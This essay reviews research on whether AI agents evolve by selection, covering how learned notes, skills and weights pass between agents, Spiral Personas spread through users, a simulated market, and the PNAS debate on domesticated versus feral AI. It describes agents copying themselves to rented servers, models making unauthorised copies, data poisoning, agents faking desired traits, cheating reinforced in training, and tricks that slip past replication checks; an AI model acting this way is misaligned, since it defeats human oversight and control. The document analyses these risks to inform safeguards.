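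Testing the Darwinian argument requires measuring how far apart agents end up after different experiences. Average scores don't show this, because agents can grow apart while their average stays the same. Asawa and colleagues ran each system five times, sometimes with the tasks in a different order, and averaged the results to reduce noise. Averaging is sensible when the goal is to rank systems, but it hides how much the runs differed. A better test of divergence would give identical agents to different customers for a month, then give every agent the same requests and measure how much their behavior differs.

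## Whether what an agent learns is passed on

Agents that serve different customers may come to differ greatly, but selection can build on those differences only if other agents acquire them. What one agent learns could reach others in at least six ways.

| Route | What other agents receive | Fidelity | What ends the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private memory | Usually nothing; a user can move it to another company's assistant | Partial, if the old assistant lists its own memories | The user deletes it or leaves |
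| Memory file for a team | Access to the same file | Exact, until someone rewrites it | Someone deletes the entry, or the project ends |
| Published skill | A file of instructions or code | Exact | Every user removes it |
| Duplicated agent | All the original's notes and instructions | Exact at the moment of copying | The operator deletes every copy |
| Weight update for all users | New weights | Exact for the weights, poor for any one agent's lesson | A later update or a new model |
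| Text that enters training data | A slight influence on the next model | Low and hard to predict | The developer filters the text out |

### Memory that stays with one user

Chat assistants normally keep a separate memory for each user, so nothing that one user's assistant learns reaches anyone else's. But Ding and colleagues warn that private memories can leak between users when a system doesn't enforce limits on who may use them.

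Users can now move the memories an AI assistant has stored about them to another company's assistant. Anthropic tells new users to give their old assistant a prompt that asks for every stored memory, with dates and, where possible, the user's exact words, according to a Japanese news report, Impress Watch's *Claude、ChatGPTなどから"記憶"の移行が可能に* (2026). The user then pastes the answer into Claude's memory settings. Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps* describes a second method, in which users download their whole chat history from ChatGPT or Claude and upload the file to Gemini.

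The chat history is an exact record, but the old assistant writes the list of memories anew and may leave things out. If each switch preserved 90% of the memories, a user who switched assistants five times would have 59% of the original ones left.

A move like this gives the old memory one successor, so the memory survives but doesn't become more common. Some selection is still possible, because a user who dislikes what the old assistant learned can start afresh.

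### Shared files and published skills

Several agents can also share one memory. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* gives an early example, in which Claude Code splits a task among subagents that all read the same CLAUDE.md file. If one subagent adds a note that the database has to be running before the tests, the others learn this when they next read the file.

Sharing a file makes the members of a team more alike, so an operator has less reason to prefer one of them, but the teams can still differ. Suppose a company has 20 teams of five agents, and each team has its own file. There are then 20 variants of the file among 100 agents. A manager who gives new teams a copy of the most productive team's file is selecting among teams.

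Skills can spread further, because their authors can publish them for anyone to install. Thousands of people may install one skill while nobody installs another, so this route can produce the large differences in copying that selection requires. However, the individuals in the Darwinian argument are then the skills, because installing a skill doesn't copy the agent that wrote it. If an agent writes a popular skill and its operator then switches the agent off, one of its habits has spread widely but the agent has left no successors.

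Withdrawing a skill from a website doesn't remove it from the computers that already have it. Ding and colleagues also describe agents that learn a procedure from one success and repeat it in situations where it doesn't fit. Publishing a skill makes this more likely, because the people who install it may work in very different conditions from its author. Some skills are harmful by design. *Personality Self-Replicators* (2026), by the pseudonymous AI safety writer Egg Syntax, treats published skills as a supply-chain risk and cites an incident called ClawHavoc as a major real example.

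### Copying a whole agent

An operator who wants another agent like the best one can copy all of that agent's files. Letta, a company that builds agents with long-term memory, points out that an agent's text memory can branch into several versions, as code does. Each branch starts with everything the original agent wrote down, and new notes are then added to it separately.

Of the six routes, this one fits Lewontin's heredity condition best. A new branch has its parent's notes but not those of other agents, as in the example of the ten agents. Letta explains that its approach makes branching easy but doesn't report how often operators do it, or whether they choose which agents to branch based on performance.

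An agent given an exact copy of another agent's files may still behave differently. A note to ask Maria before giving a refund is no help in an office where no Maria works, and the new agent may have different tools or permissions.

### Lessons that reach everyone

Weight updates usually go to all users at once. Letta's example is Cursor's model for completing code as the user types, which keeps learning from users' reactions and combines what it learns from each user with what it learns from all the others. In the earlier formula for shared lessons, this corresponds to h = 0, so selection can act only on differences between companies' models.

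Letta explains why a company might hesitate to train either one shared model or a separate model for each user. If it trains one model on everyone's private conversations, details from one user could surface in answers to another. If it trains a model for each user, it has to check each one for overfitting and forgetting. Customers' agents would differ in their weights as well as their notes if companies solved the second problem, as the CLaaS prototype tries to.

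The training method also affects what an agent can pass on. In the Redwood Research post on memetic spread, Mallen points out that training on human ratings gives an agent no intended way to send knowledge to its successors. The people who set the ratings decide how strongly to reinforce each behaviour. An agent that wanted to use this training to send knowledge would have to behave with the training in mind, and perhaps coordinate with other sessions, and even then it might fail to transmit a specific message. Training a model directly on records of earlier work could transmit facts much better, and developers may well do this on purpose.

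The slowest route is through the internet. Agents write text, people post it, and developers collect web pages to train the next model. *Persona Parasitology*, an essay that applies the biology of parasites to AI, cites research on data poisoning in which the amount of planted text needed to influence a model did not grow with the size of the training set. A small group of determined authors could therefore influence even a very large model. But data poisoning uses text designed to have a particular effect, and ordinary posts by agents are likely to have much less influence.

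Whatever the next model does learn from these pages goes into every copy of it, as with other weight updates. Rival developers that collect the same pages may give their models the same habits.

### When the model changes

A lesson that lasts for years has to survive several changes of model. In the notation for agents that learn, a developer who upgrades an agent replaces the weights θ with new weights θ′ and can leave the stored state s as it was:

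$$(\theta, s) \rightarrow (\theta', s)$$

Letta bases its whole approach on the expectation that agents will carry their memories through many model generations. It writes that "the weights are temporary; the learned context is what persists," and argues that such agents will outlast any single model.

If Letta is right, an agent with three years of notes might have run on six different models, so its notes could be under selection for much longer than any of those models.

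Letta has a commercial interest in this prediction. Moving a memory to a new model is also easier than preserving its effect. The new model may follow an old note more literally than the model that wrote it did. It may also have no use for a note that warns against a mistake only the old model made. There is some evidence that improvements outside the weights carry over, since the best scaffold from the Darwin Gödel Machine also helped a newer Claude model. But a scaffold that lets an agent edit single lines of a file is useful to almost any model, and personal notes may not be.

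Learned weights are much harder to transfer to a new model. Suppose a simple model multiplies its input by a single weight. The weight is 1, and the correct answer to the input 1 is 3, so training produces an adapter that adds 2 to the weight. The developer then releases a better model, whose weight is 2.5. Without the adapter, the new model answers 2.5, which is off by 0.5. With it, the new model answers 4.5, which is off by 1.5, because the adapter was trained to correct the old model's error. A real successor may also have a different number of weights, in which case the adapter can't be applied at all.

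A developer can get around this by keeping the examples that produced the adapter and training the new model on them. Letta similarly suggests generating training examples from an agent's notes to train the lessons into each new model's weights. Both methods pass on lessons as text, so the new model can learn them only as well as the text records them.

*Modular Memory is the Key to Continual Learning Agents* (Dorovatas, Schwerin et al., 2026) sets out a popular design for continual learning, in which an agent has a long-term memory that it can use immediately and the main model is occasionally trained on what has accumulated there. The agent would then need to look things up less often, and it could compress or forget some stored memories to free up space. This is sensible for a model that stays in use. But if the agent deletes a note after the weights have absorbed it, the lesson exists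 only in the current model and may be lost at the next upgrade. An operator who wants lessons to last would have to archive the notes, even though the agent no longer needs them.

### Easy to read and easy to copy

People can read, correct and restore a text memory more easily than weights, but text is also easier to copy, by the agent as well as its operator. *Personality Self-Replicators* considers agents built with OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold. Anyone can download the scaffold, so only about 50 kilobytes of text are specific to a particular agent. Even with a long history, the total might be one megabyte, which a slow home connection can upload in less than a second. The weights of a large model might be a terabyte, which would take about nine days to upload on the same connection.

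The comparison exaggerates the importance of size, because a data centre's connection could be a thousand times faster and send the weights in about 13 minutes. Anyone trying to take them would still have to get past the developer's security and find expensive hardware to run them on. Copying only the text files avoids both problems, because the copied agent can keep using a company's model over the internet.

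In Egg Syntax's harmless example, a user asks her agent to copy itself. The agent rents a server with her account, installs OpenClaw, transfers its personality files and starts the copy. It would be worrying if an agent did this unsupervised. Copies could then change by adding to their own files, and those best at getting money and staying online would become more common. Egg Syntax expects such agents to become both better at spreading and more inclined to spread.

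To end such a line, someone would first have to find the copies, which would be hard to tell apart from other programs that send requests to a language model. Hosting companies could then shut down the servers, AI companies could refuse the requests, and payment services could block the money. Each measure has gaps; for example, an agent could switch to an open-weight model or a different host. Egg Syntax compares the problem to computer viruses. In 2021 police in eight countries acted together against the Emotet malware, but within a year it was spreading again.

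Egg Syntax presents this as a threat model, rates the danger well below that of a model stealing its own weights, and doubts that it threatens humanity's survival. A project called Moltbunker advertised hosting that would let agents run and copy themselves without central control, but Egg Syntax thought it was probably a cryptocurrency scam. The essay recommends testing whether agents can set up a copy, keep it running for a week, and make further copies, and measuring how often they try.

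The LessWrong post recommends text memory for safety reasons but acknowledges that it makes this kind of copying easier. It still treats lessons that spread through shared memories nobody can read as the greater risk. That ranking seems reasonable for supervised agents, where a reader can catch a bad note before it spreads, but less so for agents that have escaped supervision, because readable notes offer no protection if nobody is reading them.

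The trade-off also has exceptions. An adapter can be a fairly small file, but it depends on one particular model. If that model's weights are public, anyone can copy the adapter and use it. An operator can also keep readable notes in a store that the agent cannot export, though this depends on who controls the copying.

### Information and inherited traits

In July 2026, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that the company had meant to keep isolated exchanged information on an unsanctioned message board, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report by the outside evaluator METR. Information can spread widely this way without natural selection among agents. Natural selection would also require that agents pass what they learned to their own successors, and that learning it affect how many successors they leave.

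Suppose one agent discovers that a database lists prices in cents and tells 1,000 others. All of them now do better work, but none gains an advantage over the rest. If the agent instead keeps the discovery to itself, and its operator makes ten copies of it because its reports are more accurate, then knowing about the cents is an inherited trait that affects which agents are copied.

Agents can also acquire dispositions through training. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that complex forms of cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and that training then reinforced them. Every agent that runs on such a model starts with the disposition, even if it never communicates with another agent. Whether the disposition spreads further depends on what the developer does with the model, and in this case OpenAI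 quarantined the weights.

### Personas that spread through people

The best-documented case of AI behaviour that promotes its own copying involves human helpers. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), Adele Lopez describes personas, or characters a chatbot takes on, that persuaded users to help create more of them. Lopez calls them Spiral Personas because they often bring up spirals and recursion. They appeared mostly in GPT-4o, a model OpenAI offered in ChatGPT.

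Typically, a user announced on Reddit that an AI had "awakened" and began posting long texts that the AI had largely written. Some users then published "seeds", short prompts meant to bring out similar personas in other people's chatbots. Others saved "spores", fuller descriptions that let users revive one particular persona later or on another company's model. Many of the longer texts were explicitly meant to get the personas' ideas into the training data of future models. Lopez documents these attempts but not whether any worked.

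A seed is a short text that people can copy exactly, and a persona that encourages its user to publish seeds has a trait that affects further copying. Lopez tried a few seeds on ChatGPT 5, and about half produced a persona of the right kind. CivAI's *Parasitic AI* reports that about 30% of cases went on to some project, such as making spores. If each project led n people to try a seed, and both figures held, the average number of new projects from each one would be

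$$R = n \times 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.15n$$

So at least seven people would have to try a seed for every project, or the number of projects would shrink. This estimate is rough, because Lopez tried so few seeds and not every project involved publishing them. But it shows that a seed can work half the time and still die out.

Much of the growth may have happened without copying. Lopez found that the main themes seemed to arise independently in most cases, and some users were upset to see what they thought were their own insights in other people's posts. Thousands of people were using the same model, so similar personas could appear without being copied from one another. According to Lopez, GPT-4o was almost the only model that produced these personas unprompted. The seeds that worked on ChatGPT 5 must therefore have contributed something, but Lopez also found that nearly any model would produce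 such a persona for a user who was trying to get one. It isn't clear that a seed passed on anything more specific than a request for such a persona.

The timing also suggests that the model was a cause. Cases were very rare before January 2025 and surged at the start of April. Many users credited their persona's development to ChatGPT's new ability to remember past chats, but that arrived on April 10, after the surge had begun. Lopez thinks an update to GPT-4o on March 27 is a likelier cause. The phenomenon declined noticeably in August, when OpenAI retired GPT-4o, even though the company brought the model back within days. People still had the text of the seeds and spores, but fewer were using it or getting the same results.

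Lopez gathered these cases by reading through hundreds of online accounts, which would not include users who never post. In the discussion of the post, one commenter objected to the comparison with parasites, arguing that people who believed they were helping a sentient being in distress had an ordinary reason to spread its messages. Lopez agreed that altruism played a part but thought the personas had also given users an inflated sense of their own importance. Both explanations are compatible with selection, which requires only that some texts prompt more copying than others.

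*Persona Parasitology* argues that selection acts on the pattern of information, and that the persona is more like a symptom. A persona may sincerely want peaceful coexistence and still belong to a pattern that spreads by exploiting people. The essay also predicts that how a pattern spreads will affect how much it harms people. A pattern that depends on a long relationship with one user is more likely to persist if that user stays well, whereas one that spreads through training data needs the user only until the text is online. If patterns passed directly between AI systems, nothing would select against harming people.

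The essay predicts that, if selection is strong, distinct strains should have appeared by late 2026, some suited to long private relationships and others to rapid posting. If the personas still had the same style, audience and ways of spreading, that would count against strong selection, although a small population with generations lasting days or weeks might need longer to diverge. The essay also expects habits that help a persona survive a change of model, such as asking for continuity or encouraging users to spread seeds, to last longer than decorative ones such as spirals. A researcher could check this by comparing seeds from 2025 with those now in circulation, and by trying both on the same models, with ordinary requests for a mystical persona as a control.

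## Who decides which changes are kept

Even if agents inherit everything that earlier agents learned, selection favours selfish agents only if their selfishness gets them copied. That depends on who copies them and on what grounds. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) used the same method of inheritance in two markets that charged agents for different things.

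Each run had 20 agents and 25 rounds. In every round, all the agents answered the same arithmetic question, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). They all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions that a model reads before each question. Each agent started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, it paid a fine of 500 for each wrong answer. In the other, it paid one unit for every token it wrote and nothing for mistakes. When an agent went bankrupt, the program picked one of the five most profitable agents, had Claude rewrite that agent's prompt "with variation", and started a new agent with the new prompt. The agents had no memory, got no feedback and never learned how the market worked.

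At first, the average agent lost about the same amount in both markets. It got 37% of answers right and used about 310 tokens per question, which led to a loss of roughly 215 units a round in the first market and 210 in the second. The table gives averages over ten runs. In the control runs, which involved no money, the program replaced two randomly chosen agents each round with rewritten copies of other randomly chosen agents.

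| Condition | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Control | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

Late prompts included "Double-check your calculations" in the first market and "Silence is mandatory" in the second. In eight of the ten runs with token charges, all the final agents descended from a single founder. The rise in the control runs could be chance, but it is weak evidence that Claude's rewriting tends to produce prompts that encourage fuller working. If so, selection in the token market had to overcome that tendency.

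Nobody in that market gained anything by being wrong. Accuracy collapsed because the model does arithmetic better when it writes out the steps, so the accurate agents were mostly the expensive ones (the correlation was 0.82). The Price equation shows why this is enough. If an agent's relative fitness w falls in a straight line as its token use T rises, so that w = a − bT, then for accuracy Z

$$\mathrm{Cov}(w, Z) = -b\,\mathrm{Cov}(T, Z)$$

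Accuracy doesn't appear in the formula for fitness, but it falls anyway because it goes with token use.

It is unrealistic for a customer to keep paying for wrong sums, since they could check them with a calculator. Pilgrim and colleagues point out that in many other kinds of work people can't or don't check the answers, and that most real systems limit or charge for tokens. They compare their cheap, useless agents to the selfish agents in Hendrycks's argument, although no agent in the experiment was pursuing its own interests.

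### Domestication

If the outcome depends on what gets copied, people may be able to choose the outcome. Boudry and Friederich develop this idea in *The Selfish Machine* by comparing AI systems to domesticated animals. Biologists usually call animals domesticated if humans control their reproduction. Many dog breeders wanted meek, obedient dogs, so they killed aggressive ones or kept them from breeding. This breeding met all three of Lewontin's conditions, and it produced the opposite of selfishness. Animals that regain control of their reproduction "go feral". House cats are somewhere in between, since most roam unsupervised and choose their own mates.

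By this test, AI models are domesticated. People decided to build and release GPT-5; it did not emerge from slightly different copies of GPT-4 competing in the wild. Even developers who use evolutionary search decide when to start it and what to do with the winners. Boudry and Friederich expect developers to weed out systems that seem deceitful or hungry for power, so those traits should normally reduce a system's chance of having successors.

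Boudry and Friederich warn that domesticated AI systems could still be dangerous. Some breeders have deliberately bred vicious dogs. An army that kept whichever AI systems killed most effectively would also be domesticating them, because it would control which ones had successors. We therefore can't use the argument to predict how AI systems will behave until we know what the people in charge want, and whether they can tell if they have got it.

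Unlike a dog, an intelligent system might also work out which traits its breeders want and fake them. Boudry and Friederich reply that a system with a motive to cheat the selection process must already be somewhat selfish, so the objection assumes what it is supposed to explain. This is a good reply if the question is where selfishness first comes from. But an agent could become slightly selfish by learning from badly chosen rewards, and breeders who judge by appearances would fail to remove that selfishness.

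### The exchange in PNAS

The abstract of Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's paper on evolvable AI, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* on April 20, 2026, distinguishes two kinds of scenario. In "breeder" scenarios, humans set the criteria for success and control reproduction. In "ecosystem" scenarios, selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. This is nearly the same as the distinction between domesticated and feral AI. Both sides think ecosystem scenarios are dangerous, but they disagree about how secure human control is in breeder scenarios and how close AI has come to escaping it.

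The April paper argued that the comparison with domestic animals assumes central control. Anyone can copy and modify a model with public weights, or a template for an agent, and users, hobbyists and competitors all affect which versions spread. Müller and colleagues wrote that this "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology". A company may select for docility, but a platform that builds on its model may then select for engagement, and criminals for skill at attacking computers. The paper also argued that breeders of plants and animals selected for traits such as milk or fur colour, which had no effect on who was in control, whereas developers select AI systems for intelligence, and superior intelligence is what let people control animals.

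Boudry's commentary *Domesticated, not feral*, published in PNAS in July, condenses an essay that had appeared in Quillette and on Boudry's blog. In the blog version, Boudry argues that selection by many people is still breeding, even when nobody coordinates it. Thousands of people produced medieval crops and dog breeds without a central programme, often without meaning to. Because they wanted different things, dogs evolved in many directions rather than towards one dangerous type. An AI that criminals select for attacks may do great harm, but it serves the criminals' purposes, much as an addictive cigarette serves the company that designed it. As for intelligence, people have selected chess programs for playing strength for decades, and the programs now far surpass any grandmaster without being harder to control.

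The chess example is weaker than it looks because chess programs improved at something that has no bearing on human control. The same may not be true of an agent that has to understand people and plan around obstacles. Boudry and Friederich themselves describe a chess program's goal as narrow and say the program has no conception of what it is or how people trained it. They also expect developers to have strong incentives to build systems that do understand their own situation.

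This disagreement has the same form as the result in the token market. Let A be an agent's ability and K the ease with which people can control it, both measured in standard deviations from the average. Suppose people copy agents partly for ability, with weight b, and partly for controllability, with weight c, so that w = 1 + bA + cK. Then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(w, K) = br + c$$

where r is the correlation between ability and controllability among the agents. If r is zero, as Boudry's chess example suggests, any preference for controllable agents will make agents more controllable. If r is −0.5, that preference must be half as strong as the preference for ability just to stop controllability from falling. It must be stronger still if tests measure controllability badly, because people can select only for what they observe. Neither side estimates r.

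Müller and colleagues replied in PNAS on July 2. They said that complex systems are difficult to judge by their outward behaviour and that there is a trade-off between usefulness and controllability, which in effect means that r is negative. They also cited experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly prompted to, and others in which models broke into computers to make unauthorised copies. They acknowledged that evolution had not produced this behaviour, but argued that the behaviour makes a move to the ecosystem scenario possible.

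Their more general argument was the precautionary principle, from the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment. It holds that when damage could be serious or irreversible, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to delay cost-effective measures. In a follow-up essay, Boudry objects that precautions can also do harm. During the pandemic, for example, several countries suspended AstraZeneca's vaccine because of rare blood clots, even though COVID caused far more of them. But he allows that a narrower rule for catastrophic and irreversible risks may be reasonable.

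Both sides had conceded a good deal by the end of the exchange. Boudry accepts that people will increasingly select AI systems without understanding how they work, and that efforts to wipe out feral AI would favour the versions hardest to kill. Boudry also thinks it plausible that some systems will eventually go feral, by accident or because somebody wants them to, and supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. Müller and colleagues concede that experts disagree on the size of the danger. They also accept that the virus behind COVID had evolved in animals before it reached people, while evolvable AI "may just be at the first steps".

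The remaining dispute is mostly about how soon the danger will arrive and how bad it will be. Boudry expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without a catastrophe, and thinks we will need docile AI systems to hunt the feral ones. Müller and colleagues think nobody should be confident about the timing, because AI progress may speed up further AI progress.

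A reader of Boudry's essay added that feral dogs remain different from wolves, and still wag their tails, because centuries of breeding limit what they can become. An escaped agent that runs on a company's model over the internet may be limited in a similar way. No one would supervise the selection of its notes and instructions, but the company would still choose the model.

### Who keeps a memory

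The PNAS exchange is mostly about models and whole agents. Releasing a model is a single public decision that a company makes after testing. Memory changes far more often. If a company releases a model every two months and 10,000 agents tidy their notes every night, there are six release decisions a year and 3.65 million rounds of tidying. People can review only a tiny fraction of those rounds.

Users decide some of what stays in memory, such as by deleting a note or dropping the whole agent. Automatic routines merge some notes and discard others. Agents also decide what to keep. In their letter to PNAS, Rana and Singh cite a 2026 system called Continual Harness, in which an agent revises its own prompt, skills and memory during one continuous run. The system can also combine these revisions with updates to the model without restarting the task.

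Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* offers a way to classify such choices. It distinguishes methodical selection, in which breeders have a result in mind, from unconscious selection, in which people keep the animals they like best and change the breed without intending to, and from natural selection, in which nobody chooses.

Some choices about memory are plainly methodical. In the experiment with a software-repair agent that saved a new skill only if it passed a test, people had decided what a skill must do to be kept. Selection in the Darwin Gödel Machine is also methodical. Müller and colleagues think that such systems are gradually becoming more like an ecosystem, but Boudry points out that people chose the coding tests that largely determined which agents had offspring. Boudry is right about this system, because people also wrote the formula for choosing parents.

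But an automatic routine can run for years after its designer stops paying attention, and it may not apply the rule the designer intended. Organon's agent, for example, selected on empty data because its software couldn't read the topic labels. This was nominally breeding, but nobody was choosing anything until the agent noticed the fault.

Unconscious selection is probably more common when users decide. The Spiral Personas are the closest documented example, though it isn't clear how much selection took place. People published prompts that revived a persona because they were fond of it or believed in its message, and probably few of them were trying to breed a persona that spreads well. In ordinary work, a customer sees an agent's speed every day but may notice a skipped check only once a year. If customers keep quick agents and drop slow ones, they will select for carelessness without meaning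 to, just as the token market selected for wrong answers.

Boudry counts unconscious selection as domestication, because humans still control reproduction. This fits the usual definition, but it makes domestication much less reassuring. Dogs became docile because people noticed aggression and acted on it. Customers who never see that agents skip checks can't select for careful ones, even though they control which agents survive.

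Clear cases of open competition are still rare outside simulations such as Tierra. Boudry calls computer viruses the closest thing to feral AI, and some of them mutate their own code, but they don't learn from experience as agents do. The self-copying experiments that Müller and colleagues cite show that agents can reproduce without a human decision, but don't show a population of such agents competing over many generations.

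For many learning agents, the company chooses the model and can shut the agent down, but it doesn't choose which notes are kept or which lessons the agent combines. Whether this is dangerous depends on how much the notes can change the agent's behavior and whether they can spread to other agents before anyone deletes them.

### Aircraft, reactors and cigarettes

Hendrycks expects competition to push people towards unsafe choices. Boudry and Friederich reply that aviation and nuclear power both became safer while companies competed. Airlines publicise their safety records and investigate every accident, because passengers avoid carriers they don't trust. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious failures in the airline's security, and costly legal settlements then contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power became one of the safest sources of energy per unit produced,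 even counting the accidents, although critics had predicted that companies racing to build cheap reactors would cut corners. Some analysts now think the nuclear safety rules are excessive.

These examples show that competition doesn't always make technology more dangerous, but Hendrycks doesn't claim that it does. Boudry and Friederich also say that competition is compatible with safety only if customers care about safety or regulators and courts enforce it. Boudry's comparison with cigarettes shows what can happen otherwise, since tobacco companies competed by making their products more appealing and more addictive.

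An agent's failures can be sudden, public and usually traceable, like a plane crash, or they can emerge slowly, like an illness that appears decades after a smoker's first cigarette. If an agent deletes a customer's database, the customer will complain the same day and the developer will have a strong incentive to fix the fault. But an agent that gradually learns to flatter its user may become more popular even as it gets worse.

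*The Selfish Machine* discusses two other differences between reactors and AI systems. Engineers can list the main ways a reactor might fail, such as a loss of coolant, and design against each one, but nobody can do this for an AI system that people use for almost everything. Engineers also understand reactors much better than they understand large neural networks. Boudry and Friederich reply that a system with many uses will face many tests and rules, that there is no obvious reason for any of these to favour selfishness, and that breeders managed without understanding genes. This is a reasonable answer to the fear of instinctive selfishness, but it doesn't show that regulation will make AI safe, and Boudry and Friederich allow that it might not.

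They don't consider that an agent can keep learning while it is in use. Regulators approve an aircraft design, and the design stays the same between flights. When investigators find a faulty part, airlines can replace it in every plane of that type. A developer can similarly correct a fault in a model's weights for every agent that uses them. But if a fault comes from one agent's notes, the developer can't assume that other agents have it, or that the same correction will work for those that do.

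There is some evidence that competition is improving AI models. Boudry cites Will Rinehart, who argues that companies are racing towards better alignment and that newer models score better on alignment tests. This is encouraging evidence about models at release, but much weaker evidence about agents that have worked for a year, because customers rarely see comparable scores for those agents.

### Controlling the copying of text

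Müller and colleagues propose to "gate replication", treat model variants as genetic material, and change selection pressures so that deception gives no advantage. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they want humans to keep "absolute and complete" centralised control over the reproduction of AI systems.

They demand complete control because partial control selects for ways around it. Suppose agents attempt 10,000 unauthorised copies, a security check stops 99% of them, and one agent in 10,000 knows a trick that always gets past the check. About 100 ordinary copies get through, along with one that has the trick. If these copies all try again at the same rate, about half of those that get through in the next round will have the trick, and 99% in the round after that. With a weak check that stops only half the ordinary copies, it would take 14 rounds before most of the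 successful copies had the trick.

This doesn't make the weak check better, because it lets through about 5,000 copies at the start, compared with 101 for the strict check. The strict check leaves few enough for people to track down, if somebody is looking for them. The calculation is therefore a reason to monitor what gets past a control and close the gap quickly, as well as to make the control strict.

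Rana and Singh turn the proposal into rules an auditor could apply. They would first ask whether a system can start new instances of itself, whether its prompts or memories persist in those instances, how they vary, what selects among them, and what the system can reach, such as web browsers or cloud servers. Developers of high-impact agents would then have to keep lineage records for prompts, memory states, tools and adapters. No agent could rent computing power or deploy itself without supervision, and every variant would carry a digital signature that its developer could revoke.

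Lineage records would be very useful for testing the Darwinian argument. They would show what each agent had learned just before someone copied or discarded it, which is the information the auditor lacked in the example of the ten identical agents.

Signatures work less well for memory. A signature proves that a file hasn't changed since somebody approved it, but an agent with memory changes its files constantly. If a person has to approve each edit, continual learning becomes very slow. If software signs every edit automatically, the signature shows where a file came from but not that anyone judged it safe. A developer could require human approval only for notes that go to other agents, which would be far fewer. Even then, a user can reword a lesson and give it to another assistant, and the old signature won't cover the new text.

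Controlling all copying of text is therefore unrealistic. People paste prompts into emails and publish them on Reddit, and a ban broad enough to stop this would also stop them from making backups or moving an assistant's memories to another company's assistant. Boudry supports a narrower and more practical ban on releasing self-replicating agents, but it would not cover texts that spread because people choose to share them.

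A text file does nothing until a model reads it, however, so it is more practical to control where agents run. A company can limit how many agents one account may start, require a person to approve new servers, and cut off an agent that breaks these rules. The reasoning of Müller and colleagues implies that these controls would favour agents that move to models with public weights, so regulators would need to watch especially for such moves.

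Their third proposal is to change what selection favours, which doesn't require anyone to stop text from spreading. An operator can inspect a random sample of an agent's work before copying its memory, and count skipped checks against the agent even when the customer was happy. In the market experiment, fines for wrong answers raised accuracy to 94%, even though the prompts were ordinary text and the agents never learned about the fines. But someone had to know the right answers, and for much of the work people want to give agents, finding those answers may cost more than the agent saves.
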